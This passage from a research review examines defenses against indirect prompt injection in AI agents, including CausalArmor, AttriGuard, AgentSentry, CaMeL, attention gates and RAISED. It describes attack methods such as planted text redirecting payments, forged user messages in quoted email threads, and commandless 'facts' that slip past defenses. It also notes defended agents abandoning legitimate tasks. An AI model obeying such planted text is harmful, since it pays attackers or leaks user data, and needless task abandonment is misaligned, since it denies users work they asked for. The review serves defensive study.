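Copy-guided attacks are the closest match to the presence claim. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Copy to Think*, noticed that reasoning models often repeat names from the code they are analyzing. They planted strings in code, and the act of repeating these strings was meant to cause failures such as endless repetition, an unjustified refusal or a false report that safe code was vulnerable. The strings contained no readable instruction and were not meant to fill in an argument.

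The evidence for this is limited. Li and colleagues ran the main experiment on one model with 1.5 billion parameters and one 35-line program, and they needed full access to the model. When the same string had to appear in both the code and the model's reasoning, they achieved three of five intended effects, each for a single prompt. They estimated that finding strings that worked across many prompts would take more than 8,000 days of computing, so they did not produce any.

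A simpler demonstration caused a model with 8 billion parameters to repeat itself endlessly under three different user instructions. This suggests that some effects may carry over between tasks, although repetition is probably the easiest effect to produce by copying. None of the models had tools, so these experiments did not test whether a repeated string could make an agent take an action that its user did not request.

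## Tracing an action to the text that caused it

Injection benchmarks show whether an agent paid an attacker, but rarely which part of its context led it to do so. Attribution methods estimate this by removing or rewriting part of the context and checking whether the agent would still take the same action. Several defenses use these estimates to catch attacks while an agent is working. The estimates are good at locating the source of a copied value but worse at telling an attack from ordinary tool use, because an agent making a payment the user requested also depends on outside text for the account number.

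### Removing one part of the context

The simplest method compares the probability of an action with and without one part of the context. Let *Y* be the proposed tool call, *C* the full context and *X* the part to remove. The support that *X* gives to *Y* is

Δ(*X*) = log P(*Y* | *C*) − log P(*Y* | *C* without *X*)

If the support is zero, the call is just as likely without that part. If it is large, the call depends heavily on it. (*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* also removed pieces of evidence, but to see whether unauthorized text would take their place and not to stop attacks.)

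Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, built a defense on this score. CausalArmor runs only when the agent proposes a privileged action, meaning one that could do serious or irreversible harm, such as sending money or running a command. It calculates the support from the user's request and from each tool result. It then divides each score by the number of tokens in *Y*, since a long call would otherwise get larger scores than a short one. CausalArmor flags a tool result *S* if

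Δ(*S*) / |*Y*| > Δ(*U*) / |*Y*| − τ

where *U* is the user's request and τ is an adjustable threshold. At the default of τ = 0, it flags any tool result that supports the action more than the user's request does. The *margin* is the user's support per token minus the tool result's, so a negative margin triggers the defense.

The table applies this to a transfer call of 20 tokens, with invented numbers.

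| Run | Log-probability of the call | Without the user's request | Without the lookup result | User's support per token | Lookup's support per token | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User gives Alice's number | −2 | −42 | −4 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Lookup returns Alice's number | −2 | −20 | −24 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Planted text gives Mallory's number | −4 | −6 | −44 | 0.1 | 2.0 | −1.9 |

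CausalArmor would easily flag the payment to Mallory. It would also narrowly flag the payment to Alice when her account number came from the lookup, because the number is almost impossible to guess. Suppose the number has four tokens and the model has a 1 in 250 chance of guessing each one without the lookup. Removing the lookup then lowers the log-probability by 4 × ln 250, or about 22, which is all of the lookup's support in that row. A tool result can therefore get a high score just by supplying a value that the agent must copy.

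A false alarm doesn't necessarily stop the payment. When CausalArmor flags a tool result, another model rewrites it to remove instructions and keep relevant facts. CausalArmor also blanks out the agent's reasoning after that result. The agent then tries again.

Kim and colleagues blank out the agent's reasoning because the agent may have copied the attacker's request into it. In one bank case, the agent read a planted notice and repeated the attacker's account number in its reasoning. It then paid that account even though the defense had cleaned the notice. Without the blanking step, average attack success rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. Copying also distorts removal scores. If a number from a tool result also appears in the agent's notes, removing the tool result leaves that copy behind, so the score understates the tool result's support.

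### CausalArmor's results

Many closed models don't reveal the probabilities that the score requires, so CausalArmor calculates them with a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B. The score measures which text would lead Gemma to write the call, and this may differ from the text that influenced the agent. Kim and colleagues tested several substitute models with an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, and the defense stopped nearly all attacks when the substitute had more than 12 billion parameters.

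The CausalArmor paper tests its defense on AgentDojo with the benchmark's main attack and two new ones. The table shows results for the main attack, without and with CausalArmor.

| Agent's model | Attack success | Benign tasks completed | Time on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5% → 0.6% | 53.6% → 56.3% | 1.30 times as long |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.3% → 0.0% | 89.4% → 82.5% | 1.27 times as long |
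| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1% → 0.1% | 92.8% → 86.6% | 1.22 times as long |

CausalArmor had little room to help the two stronger models on this attack, and it lowered their utility by 6 to 7 percentage points. It was more useful on DoomArena, a benchmark in which the attacker is a language model that reads the conversation and can rewrite a shop's product data. Across 115 retail tasks, CausalArmor reduced attack success against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%, while utility fell from 73.6% to 71.0%.

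Kim and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds, *T* · *M* · e^−(β + γ). *T* is the number of steps and *M* is the number of malicious actions available. β is how strongly the agent prefers the authorized action without the outside text, and γ is how much the cleaned text adds to that preference. With 10 steps, 5 malicious actions and β + γ = 10, the limit is about 0.2%. But the derivation assumes that the cleaning works, which is what a user of the defense would most want to know. *M* also counts malicious tools, whereas a payment to Mallory uses the same tool as a payment to Alice. To cover such attacks, *M* would have to count every account the agent might pay.

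### Letting outside text inform but not command

Removing a whole tool result takes away the facts in it along with any commands. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, try to take away only the commands. They define the *control effect* of outside text on a call as its log-probability in the real context minus its log-probability in a context where outside text can supply facts but cannot steer the agent. AttriGuard approximates this by running the agent a second time:

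1. The agent proposes a tool call, which the program holds back.
2. Another model rewrites the tool results. It turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into third-person reports, and it has instructions to keep names, numbers and dates. An order to send a report, for instance, becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent.
3. The agent's model chooses its next step again, with the same request and the same past actions but the rewritten tool results.
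4. If this second run does not call the same function, the program blocks the original call. If it calls the same function with the same arguments, the original call goes ahead. If only the arguments differ, a judge model decides, based on the user's request and the competing calls.
5. After a block, the agent receives an empty result with a warning and continues with the user's task.

The rewritten lookup result should still contain Alice's number, so the second run should pay her. It may also contain Mallory's number, but the rewrite has turned the order to pay it into a report. If the second run pays Alice, the judge should detect that the recipients differ and block the payment to Mallory.

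This is close to an experiment that keeps the attacker's string but removes the command. If the string's presence were enough to cause the payment, the agent would often pay Mallory in the second run too, and AttriGuard would let the payment through. No attack succeeded in He and colleagues' tests across four models, four kinds of attack and 882 AgentDojo cases. This favors the role claim over the presence claim.

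However, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the rewriting instructions also tell the model to delete anything presented as a message to the AI assistant. Two of the four attacks posed as messages from the user, so the deletion may have removed the attacker's values along with the commands. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, 12.2% of attacks succeeded against a milder version that only turned structured data into sentences, compared with none against the standard version. Nobody has reported how many would succeed if the rewriting kept every value and changed only the commands.

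AttriGuard roughly tripled the running time, from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds with Llama-3.3-70B. The share of benign tasks completed rose from 57.6% to 67.4% with Gemini and fell from 59.8% to 54.3% with Llama. Llama's completion rate fell by about 20 points on travel tasks, which can need up to 18 tool calls. Every legitimate call has to pass the test, so false alarms are more likely in longer tasks.

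He and colleagues also let an automated attacker adapt to the defense, with up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. Every successful attack aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The planted text only mentioned that more information was available there, which gave the agent a plausible reason to use the address but contained no command for AttriGuard to remove.

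### Repeating the decision after each tool result

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also reruns the agent, but it deletes only specific passages from the tool result. It targets attacks that enter the context early and take effect several steps later. After each tool result, it saves the state of the run and tries out the agent's next step without executing any tools.

In one trial, the program replaces the user's request with a fixed question. The question asks the model whether the tool result tries to control the agent, which passages do so, and what action they would lead to. The program deletes the quoted passages and then repeats the trials with the cleaned tool result. Two comparisons decide most cases:

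- With the user's request in place, does the agent still propose the same call after the cleaning?
- With the fixed question in place, does the action that the planted text was pushing for disappear after the cleaning?

If the agent no longer makes its call and the action pushed by the planted text disappears, AgentSentry treats the agent as taken over by that text. The agent then continues from the cleaned tool result. Two further rules check for a gradual shift over three tool results and for actions that match an earlier attempted takeover.

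In one example, a calendar entry contained an order to read the user's email and forward it. The agent next proposed looking up a contact and creating the event the user wanted. It still proposed both actions when the text was cleaned, so AgentSentry allowed them even though the order was already in the context. The agent then proposed reading the email. It did not propose this when the text was cleaned, and it went on to finish the user's task without reading the email.

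Zhang and colleagues tested the AgentSentry defense on 949 AgentDojo attacks with each of three models, and none succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for each model includes true success rates of up to 0.39%. With Qwen3-Max, the defense increased the time for benign tasks from 17.1 to 38.0 seconds. It was less reliable on longer tasks, where 11 of 96 attacks succeeded.

They also designed 36 attacks to exploit weaknesses in AgentSentry, and 19 of them worked when no defense was in place. AgentSentry stopped 17 of these. The other two presented the attacker's chosen recipient as an ordinary fact, so there was no command to delete. AgentSentry's trials check whether a call depends on a command, not whether a stated fact is true. In these two attacks, the agent could fill in the attacker's value while pursuing the user's task, as the supply claim would predict.

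### One comparison of the three defenses

Zhang and colleagues also ran the other two defenses on the same cases. The table gives the range across GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max, with attack success averaged over three kinds of attack.

| Defense | Attack success | Benign tasks with an intervention | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2–38.9% | 0% | 72.2–85.6% |
| CausalArmor | 12.0–13.0% | 45.4–66.0% | 68.0–71.1% |
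| AttriGuard | 1.5–7.3% | 20.6–25.8% | 71.1–76.3% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 2.1–5.2% | 75.3–80.4% |

CausalArmor and AttriGuard did worse here than in their developers' tests. Those tests used different models, and He and colleagues had excluded 62 cases that they considered outside AttriGuard's purpose. Zhang and colleagues were also comparing their own defense with competitors, so an independent test would be more convincing. But CausalArmor's high intervention rate is consistent with the worked example, because benign tasks often require the agent to copy a value from a tool result, which alone can make the margin negative.

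### From a tool call to a sentence

The defenses have to act while the agent is running. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, instead explain an action afterwards, in two stages. They start with the first part of the agent's history and add one part at a time, such as a tool result or a retrieved memory. After each addition, they measure how much more likely the action has become. The parts that cause the largest increases go on to the next stage, which scores each sentence *s* in them by adding two quantities:

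- drop: log P(*a* | context) − log P(*a* | context without *s*)
- hold: log P(*a* | *s* alone) − log P(*a* | context)

Here *a* is the action, and the context ends with the part under study. The terms for the full context cancel, so the total is log P(*a* | *s* alone) − log P(*a* | context without *s*). A sentence scores highly if the action is more likely given that sentence alone than given the rest of the context.

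Qian and colleagues tried this on eight agent runs they had designed, using Llama-3.1-70B. In one, a financial assistant had instructions to be extremely frugal but recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced the recommendation to an earlier message in which the user had ignored the assistant's advice, bought an expensive laptop and saved money as a result. The recommendation did not repeat any text from that message, so attribution can detect influence that a search for copied text would miss.

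The method does not block anything, so it has no attack success rate or utility to report. It needs access to the model's probabilities, a separate calculation for each part of the history, and further calculations for each sentence.

For the payment to Mallory, the score might distinguish an order to pay her from a record that only lists her number. Either sentence would have a large drop if it contained the only copy of the number. The order should get the higher total, because it might make the payment fairly likely by itself and a bare directory entry would not. However, the first stage gives most of the credit to whichever text mentions the number first, so the order could look less important than it was if a harmless record came before it.

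### When legitimate tool use looks like an attack

All three defenses are meant to let agents use outside facts. Kim and colleagues tell the cleaning model to keep those facts, but in their rule for raising an alarm they assume that the user's request is normally the main support for a privileged action. After Zhang and colleagues' system detects a takeover, it allows a sensitive value if the user's request, the trusted state or the cleaned tool result supports it.

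He and colleagues, who go into the most detail, say that outside text may legitimately supply evidence and values, and may determine which of the user's options the agent takes. For example, a user could tell the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it is not. An email to Carol would still be an attack. They exclude cases where the user lets outside text determine the whole action, such as a request to complete every item on a to-do list that an attacker can edit.

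Ahad and colleagues tested whether the scores reflect this distinction. They built 24 cases, six each for sending money, sending email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to a Slack workspace. Each case had a version in which the user's request contained a necessary value, such as Alice's account number, and a version in which a legitimate tool returned it. Both versions led to the same tool call, which the user had authorized. For comparison, they scored an unauthorized call to the same function, such as a payment to Mallory.

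CausalArmor's code for this part of the system was not available, so its margin was reconstructed from the published formulas and calculated with two models. The table shows how much each change lowered the margin, and a lower margin looks more like an attack.

| Change | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary value comes from a tool, not the user | 1.18 lower on average (lower in 24 of 24 cases) | 1.01 lower (24 of 24) |
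| Action becomes unauthorized | 0.53 lower on average (lower in 17 of 24 cases) | 0.46 lower (23 of 24) |

The harmless change therefore had about twice the average effect of the harmful one. It had the larger effect in 23 of 24 cases with Llama, but in only 14 of 24 with Gemma.

The value that changed places accounted for 99.7% of the harmless shift with Llama and 96.4% with Gemma, so the margin mostly depended on where the copied string appeared. Unauthorized calls still had lower margins on average, so the margin provides some information about attacks. But a threshold that flagged no authorized calls would have caught only 25% of the unauthorized ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

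Ordinary benchmark tasks showed the same tendency. In 29 privileged actions without an attack, the user's request was the stronger influence in 75% of cases where the user had supplied the necessary value, but in only 17% where the agent had to get it from a tool. Ahad and colleagues note that Sequeira and colleagues, who developed a separate system with the similar name Agent-Sentry, also found benign actions whose values came entirely from untrusted text. Ahad and colleagues' reconstruction of CausalArmor started cleaning tool results in 18 of 26 benign decisions.

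The matched cases were artificial, and the models scored unauthorized calls that the experimenters had chosen, not calls an agent had made. The results therefore cannot show how often real agents would trigger false alarms. The comparison does isolate the effect of a value's source, because only the source changed between matched cases.

### From a score to a blocked action

Ahad and colleagues also ran the matched calls through AttriGuard, 240 times for each type. It blocked 47.1% of the authorized calls and 36.3% of the unauthorized ones. The 95% interval for the unauthorized rate minus the authorized rate runs from -36.3 to 14.6 percentage points, so the test does not show which type AttriGuard blocks more often.

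Most of the unauthorized calls that AttriGuard allowed never reached the judge model. AttriGuard automatically allows a call if the second run proposes exactly the same one, and 57.5% of unauthorized calls passed this way, compared with 29.2% of authorized calls. The judge blocked 85% of the unauthorized calls it received and 66% of the authorized ones. When an unauthorized call passed automatically, the second run must have reproduced the unauthorized value, even though the rewriting should have removed the commands from the surrounding text. This seems to offer some support for the presence claim, but the experiment does not establish why the second run produced that value.

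AttriGuard did better in complete runs of 14 natural tasks. When outside text contained an instruction that conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 24.3% of 70 runs without the defense and 2.9% of 70 with it. The authorized outcome rose from 54.3% to 67.1%, but the interval for that change includes zero. These runs used a single fixed instruction, so they provide little evidence about attackers who adapt.

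The complete runs also show why the share of blocked calls is a poor measure of a defense. In the runs with a conflicting instruction, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorized calls, and in 12 of those cases the agent then did what the user had asked. It also blocked 9 authorized calls, and the agent did not recover from any of them. A flaw in the tested version let another 18 of 168 privileged calls run without the usual check.

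A monitor that reads the text that influenced an action can also fail to distinguish authorized actions from unauthorized ones. AgentWatcher finds the text that most influenced an action and applies written rules to it. When outside text agreed with the user, it flagged 4 of 24 authorized actions and 21 of 24 unauthorized ones. When the text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 48 actions. The conflicting text was suspicious, but AgentWatcher also flagged agents that ignored it and did what the user wanted.

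### Separating the value from the decision to act

These results support the supply claim, since removal scores closely track the source of a copied value. They are much weaker evidence about whether the value's presence made the agent act. Removing a whole tool result removes both the value and any reason to use it, and an unguessable value produces a high score by itself.

A finer calculation could partly separate the two. The log-probability of a transfer call is a sum over its parts:

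log P(call) = log P(tool) + log P(recipient | tool) + log P(amount | tool, recipient)

An experimenter could remove the planted text and measure the change in each term. If the agent was only supposed to summarize a document, a large change in the first term would show that the text influenced the decision to make a payment. A change in the recipient term alone would suggest that the text mainly supplied the recipient. CausalArmor averages over the whole call, which hides this difference.

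Deleting only the command and repeating the calculation would test the presence claim. If the first term stayed high, the number or some other remaining text would be influencing the decision.

The split would not help with Alice's dinner bill, because the user has already asked for a payment. The first term would be high whether the agent paid Alice or Mallory, and the recipient term would depend on the lookup in both runs. Attribution could show which entry the agent copied the number from, but the program would still need a trusted record to check that the account was Alice's.

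## Defenses that hide untrusted text or weaken attention to it

Attribution-based defenses let the agent read planted text and then check the action it proposes. Other defenses hide untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions, or reduce the model's attention to it. These defenses also provide a rough test of copying. If attacks depend on copying, limiting what the model can read or attend to should make them fail, but it should also make the agent worse at tasks that need values from tool results, such as paying Alice.

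### CaMeL: moving a value without reading it

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by the software developer Simon Willison to split an agent into two models, one that plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools. The planner refers to the second model's output by a label, so it can pass the output on without reading it.

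CaMeL's planner writes the whole task as a Python program before any tool runs. For Alice's dinner bill, the program would have three steps:

1. Call the lookup tool and store the result in a variable.
2. Have the second model extract Alice's account number from that variable.
3. Call the transfer tool with the extracted number and $45.

A separate interpreter runs the program, so ordinary software moves the account number and the planner never sees it.

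*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the guarantee as *control-flow integrity*. The planner writes the program based on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions, and the agent can take only the actions in that program. Planted text therefore can't add a payment to Mallory.

Untrusted text can still change the value of a variable. If the lookup result gives Mallory's number as Alice's, the program will pay Mallory. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL addresses this by recording where each value came from and who may read it, then checking these records against a policy before every tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what such a policy can stop. But a policy can't distinguish Mallory's number from Alice's if the record names only the lookup tool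 as the source. CaMeL also doesn't protect against an attacker who only wants to slant a written answer, such as a summary.

### CaMeL's effect on attacks and tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, so their results show the effect of hiding text from the planner. They split each AgentDojo environment among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the change came from GPT-4.1 (36.1% to 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6% to 0.4%), because nearly all the attacks already failed on the other three models.

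In each of the few attacks that still succeeded, one agent put text from a tool result into its message to another agent, whose planner treated the message as its user's request. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made the agents pass such text as hidden variables, no attack succeeded.

These results fit both the presence claim and the role claim, because hiding a passage removes the attacker's string along with the command.

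On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any results. In some runs, a tool returned data for the wrong period and the program used it anyway. The program could still copy values for the agents, but the agents could no longer react to what they found.

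Other tests of CaMeL also found low utility. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version stopped all 629 AgentDojo attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 benign tasks. For *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) designed 60 tasks that the agent cannot plan fully in advance. Each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this kind of replanning. With CaMeL, the four models in their main test completed no AgentDyn tasks, and no attacks succeeded. Without a defense, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks, and 37.8% of the attacks succeeded.

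Those four models are now old, and newer ones may write better plans. But a plan for an open-ended task has to cover many more possibilities. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for operating a computer averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. About 40% of the branch conditions depended on something the agent would observe, compared with 14% for AgentDojo. Planted text can influence which of the planned branches the program takes, though it can't add new ones.

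### Masking parts of a web page

A web agent usually has to look at a page to know what it can click, so it is hard for the agent to plan without reading anything. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding only the parts that the page's owner can't vouch for, such as reviews and comments. The agent sees a labeled placeholder for each hidden part and otherwise works step by step as usual.

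If the agent needs information from a hidden part, it asks a separate model a question and specifies the answer type: true or false, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or a choice from a fixed list. An attacker may control the answer but can't use it to send the agent a sentence. The guarantee depends on an honest site owner and on correct labels for every part of the page. Owners could label their own pages. Nikolić and colleagues also had a model infer labels from page structure with the text removed. Of the element types that the model or a person marked as untrusted, the model missed 0% on Reddit, 5.8% on Booking and 8.5% on GitLab.

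Tests of the defense used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. No attack succeeded in a strengthened version of WASP, a benchmark for web agents. On 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, the agents did about as well with the defense as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Half of these tasks needed information from hidden text, but the agents could get it through the allowed answer types.

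On a real GitLab installation, the agents failed some of the 41 tasks because they needed free text that was hidden from them, for instance to say what feature someone had requested. When the user could approve such text before the agent saw it, utility returned to its original level. The copying test predicts these failures, though some of the tasks may have required understanding the text as well as copying it.

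Wrong values can still reach the agent. Nikolić and colleagues assume that an attacker can make the separate model return any answer of the right type. An all-digit account number could pass as a whole number, so an agent that looked up Alice's number in a hidden part of the page could receive Mallory's. Data injection exploits the same weakness in undefended agents.

### Using attention to find and delete injections

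Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, use attention to locate planted text. Their defense, Rennervate, works in four steps:

1. The model starts its response, and Rennervate records how strongly up to 32 response tokens attend to each token of the outside text, in every attention head.
2. A small trained classifier combines these measurements, giving more weight to the most useful heads and response tokens, and scores each outside token as clean or injected.
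3. Rennervate averages each score with those of neighboring tokens to smooth out isolated mistakes.
4. It deletes the tokens that it still classifies as injected, and the model works from the cleaned text.

Rennervate reads the model's attention without changing it, and its effect on the final response is the same as hiding text. A head with a high weight is useful for finding injections, but it isn't necessarily a copying head.

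Zhong and colleagues tested five older models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. Without a defense, attacks succeeded in 60.8% to 85.9% of 1,000 cases, depending on the model. With Rennervate, at most 0.2% succeeded. Responses to the cleaned text were slightly worse than responses to text that had never contained an injection. They won 43.6% to 46.8% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. Detection accuracy ranged from 80.2% to 100% on types of text absent from the training data. Zhong and colleagues report that Rennervate also withstood attackers who adapted to it.

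These attacks worked even though the model couldn't copy the answers from the documents. Each planted instruction was a simple question, such as what the first month of the year is, and an attack counted as successful if the model gave the answer. Zhong and colleagues excluded documents that already contained the answer. The tasks involved only text, however, and an agent that pays Mallory would still need a source for her account number.

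### Learned attention gates

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov and colleagues change attention directly. The surrounding program marks system prompts, user messages and the model's own output as trusted, and tool results as untrusted. Each attention head then has learned gates with values between 0 and 1, which scale its attention to each kind of text. If *a*ⱼ is a head's usual attention to token *j* and *s*ⱼ is the gate for that kind of token, the new attention is

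*a*ⱼ*s*ⱼ / Σₖ *a*ₖ*s*ₖ

If a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and a planted instruction, a gate of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text changes the split to about 91% and 9%. Another head can have equal gates, which leave its attention to the tool result unchanged.

Shilov and colleagues trained only the gates, using pairs of responses in which the better one followed the user and the worse one followed an injection. This meant 46,080 numbers for Llama-3.3-70B and 18,432 for gpt-oss-20b. The Llama results without and with the gates were:

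| Benchmark | Attack success | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 23.1% → 0.9% | 53.7% → 58.5% |
| AgentDyn | 18.5% → 1.4% | 33.7% → 18.3% |

They also trained another language model to write injections and improve them by trial and error. Its best attacks succeeded 97% of the time against gpt-oss-20b without a defense and 10% with the gates. For Llama, the rates were 99% and 1%. These tests counted an attack as successful if the agent's first tool call used the attacker's chosen tool, whatever the arguments, so the rates may include attempts in which the agent copied the details incorrectly.

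An attacker with full access to the model can still get past the gates. Shilov and colleagues tuned an optimization method specifically against them, and it succeeded in half of its test cases, using about three times as much computation as it needed without the gates. The gates may also miss planted text that the agent has repeated in its own reasoning, because the program marks the agent's output as trusted.

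### Whether the gates reduce copying

Shilov and colleagues did not test whether the heads with the strongest gates are copying heads. In their closest experiment, they replaced the learned gates in gpt-oss-20b with one setting shared by all heads. The table's first column gives the weight of untrusted text relative to trusted text, calculated from their settings. Each result gives the tasks completed under attack, followed by the attack success rate.

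| Weight of untrusted text | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| 24% in every head | 60.8%, 11.1% | 50.5%, 24.3% |
| 9% in every head | 50.8%, 1.5% | 31.6%, 5.0% |
| 4% in every head | 22.6%, under 0.4% | 2.7%, under 0.4% |
| Learned separately for each head | 59.6%, 1.1% | 45.9%, 3.9% |

Weakening every attention head stopped the attacks but also left the agent unable to do most of its work. The learned gates stopped nearly as many attacks and impaired the agent's work much less. The heads that make an agent follow planted instructions therefore seem at least partly separate from those it needs to use tool results.

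The gates also treat all tool results alike. They can't block a head's access to Mallory's number without also blocking its access to Alice's, because both arrive as untrusted text. If the gates worked by preventing copying, the agent should also have done worse on ordinary AgentDojo tasks, many of which require values from tool results. But Llama completed slightly more of those tasks with the gates than without them. This favors the role claim, under which an agent can lose its tendency to obey planted text and still copy from it.

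Llama's loss on AgentDyn complicates the argument. Those tasks require the agent to follow helpful instructions in tool results, and the gates may have suppressed these along with the bad ones. That would still fit the role claim. But the tasks are also longer, so a small drop in copying accuracy could have added up. Researchers could test the second explanation by hiding an account number in a long tool result and measuring how often the model retrieves it with and without the gates.

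### RAISED: resisting injections without losing access to the text

In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) noticed that models trained to resist injections sometimes stop halfway through legitimate tasks. In one example, an agent had to change a password using a verification code available from a tool. The original model did this, but the defended model stopped and asked the user for the code. Their approach neither hides text nor restricts attention.

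To avoid this, they have the original model invent tasks that require it to act on information from tools, solve them, and write injections for the tool results. They then train a copy of the model on the same runs, with or without the injections. At each token, the training minimizes

KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

where *q* is the original model's probabilities for the next token in the clean run, *p* is the copy's probabilities, and KL measures how far *p* is from *q*. If the original model gives the next digit of Alice's account number a probability of 98%, the copy must learn to do the same even when the lookup result also contains an order to pay Mallory. The copy is rewarded for copying accurately from the clean part of the tool result.

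With Gemma-4-12B, RAISED reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0%, while benign utility fell only from 84.5% to 83.5%. On AgentDyn, attack success fell from 53.4% to 1.6% and utility from 61.7% to 60.0%. SecAlign++, an earlier training method that rewards responses to the user over responses to the injection, stopped about as many attacks but reduced AgentDyn utility to 45.6%. With Qwen3.8-27B, which already resisted most attacks, RAISED reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 5.8% to 0.9%.

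These attacks did not adapt to the defense, which is a serious gap. In Shilov and colleagues' tests of gpt-oss-20b, SecAlign++ also resisted every fixed InjecAgent attack, but their trained attacker succeeded against it 85% of the time.

The results still show that an agent can become much more resistant to injection without becoming generally worse at copying. This makes it hard to defend a strong version of the presence claim, in which any model that copies well is easy to steer. The results don't rule out a weaker version, because the training penalizes every increase in probability that planted text causes. It would reduce a surface-form effect from Mallory's number as well as a tendency to obey the order to pay her. Testing both models on tool results that merely list Mallory's number would help show which of these changed.

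### The argument that injection may be unavoidable

All of these defenses assume a workable boundary between text an agent should act on and text it should not. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that no fixed boundary works, because whether an action is appropriate depends on facts the agent may be unable to check. For example, an email might say that the department head has approved a refund. The agent should pay the refund if that is true, but the same email is an attack if it is false.

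The proof compares an attack with a genuine request when the agent sees exactly the same text in both cases and can't verify the claim. If the agent acts with probability *p*, it carries out the attack with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. An agent that acts 10% of the time stops 90% of the attacks but also refuses 90% of the genuine requests. Better training can't reduce both error rates, because they always add up to 100%.

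Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested an email assistant whose user had not authorized it to send anything. Ordinary emails with false claims of authority made Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a message in 0.67% of cases. When another model could rewrite the emails over repeated attempts, the rate rose to 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user inside a quoted thread, which the assistant then treated as a real instruction. The role claim predicts this mistake about who wrote the text. If the assistant declined because a detail was missing, the attacker added that detail to the forged message, which fits the supply claim.

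Low attack rates on AgentDojo do not refute this argument, because most of its planted instructions are unrelated to the user's task and an agent can safely ignore them. CaMeL prevents a forged approval from adding an action. But if the user asks it to pay all approved refunds, its program needs a branch for approved ones, and a forged approval can trigger that branch. With page masking, the same forgery could turn a "false" answer into "true". The attention gates depend on someone else to decide which sources are trusted. RAISED needs examples in which the trainer knows what was planted, and a forgery identical to a real approval would train the model to treat the same text in conflicting ways.

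Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof does not show that an agent will always face two situations it can't tell apart, since that depends on what it can verify. A signed approval or a saved contact would distinguish many real requests from forged ones. The agent can also ask the user, as COBRA, the system in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), does for any security-critical value that neither the request nor an authorized source provides. If the lookup tool were not an authorized source, the user would have to enter Alice's account number, and Mallory's planted number would no longer determine who got paid.
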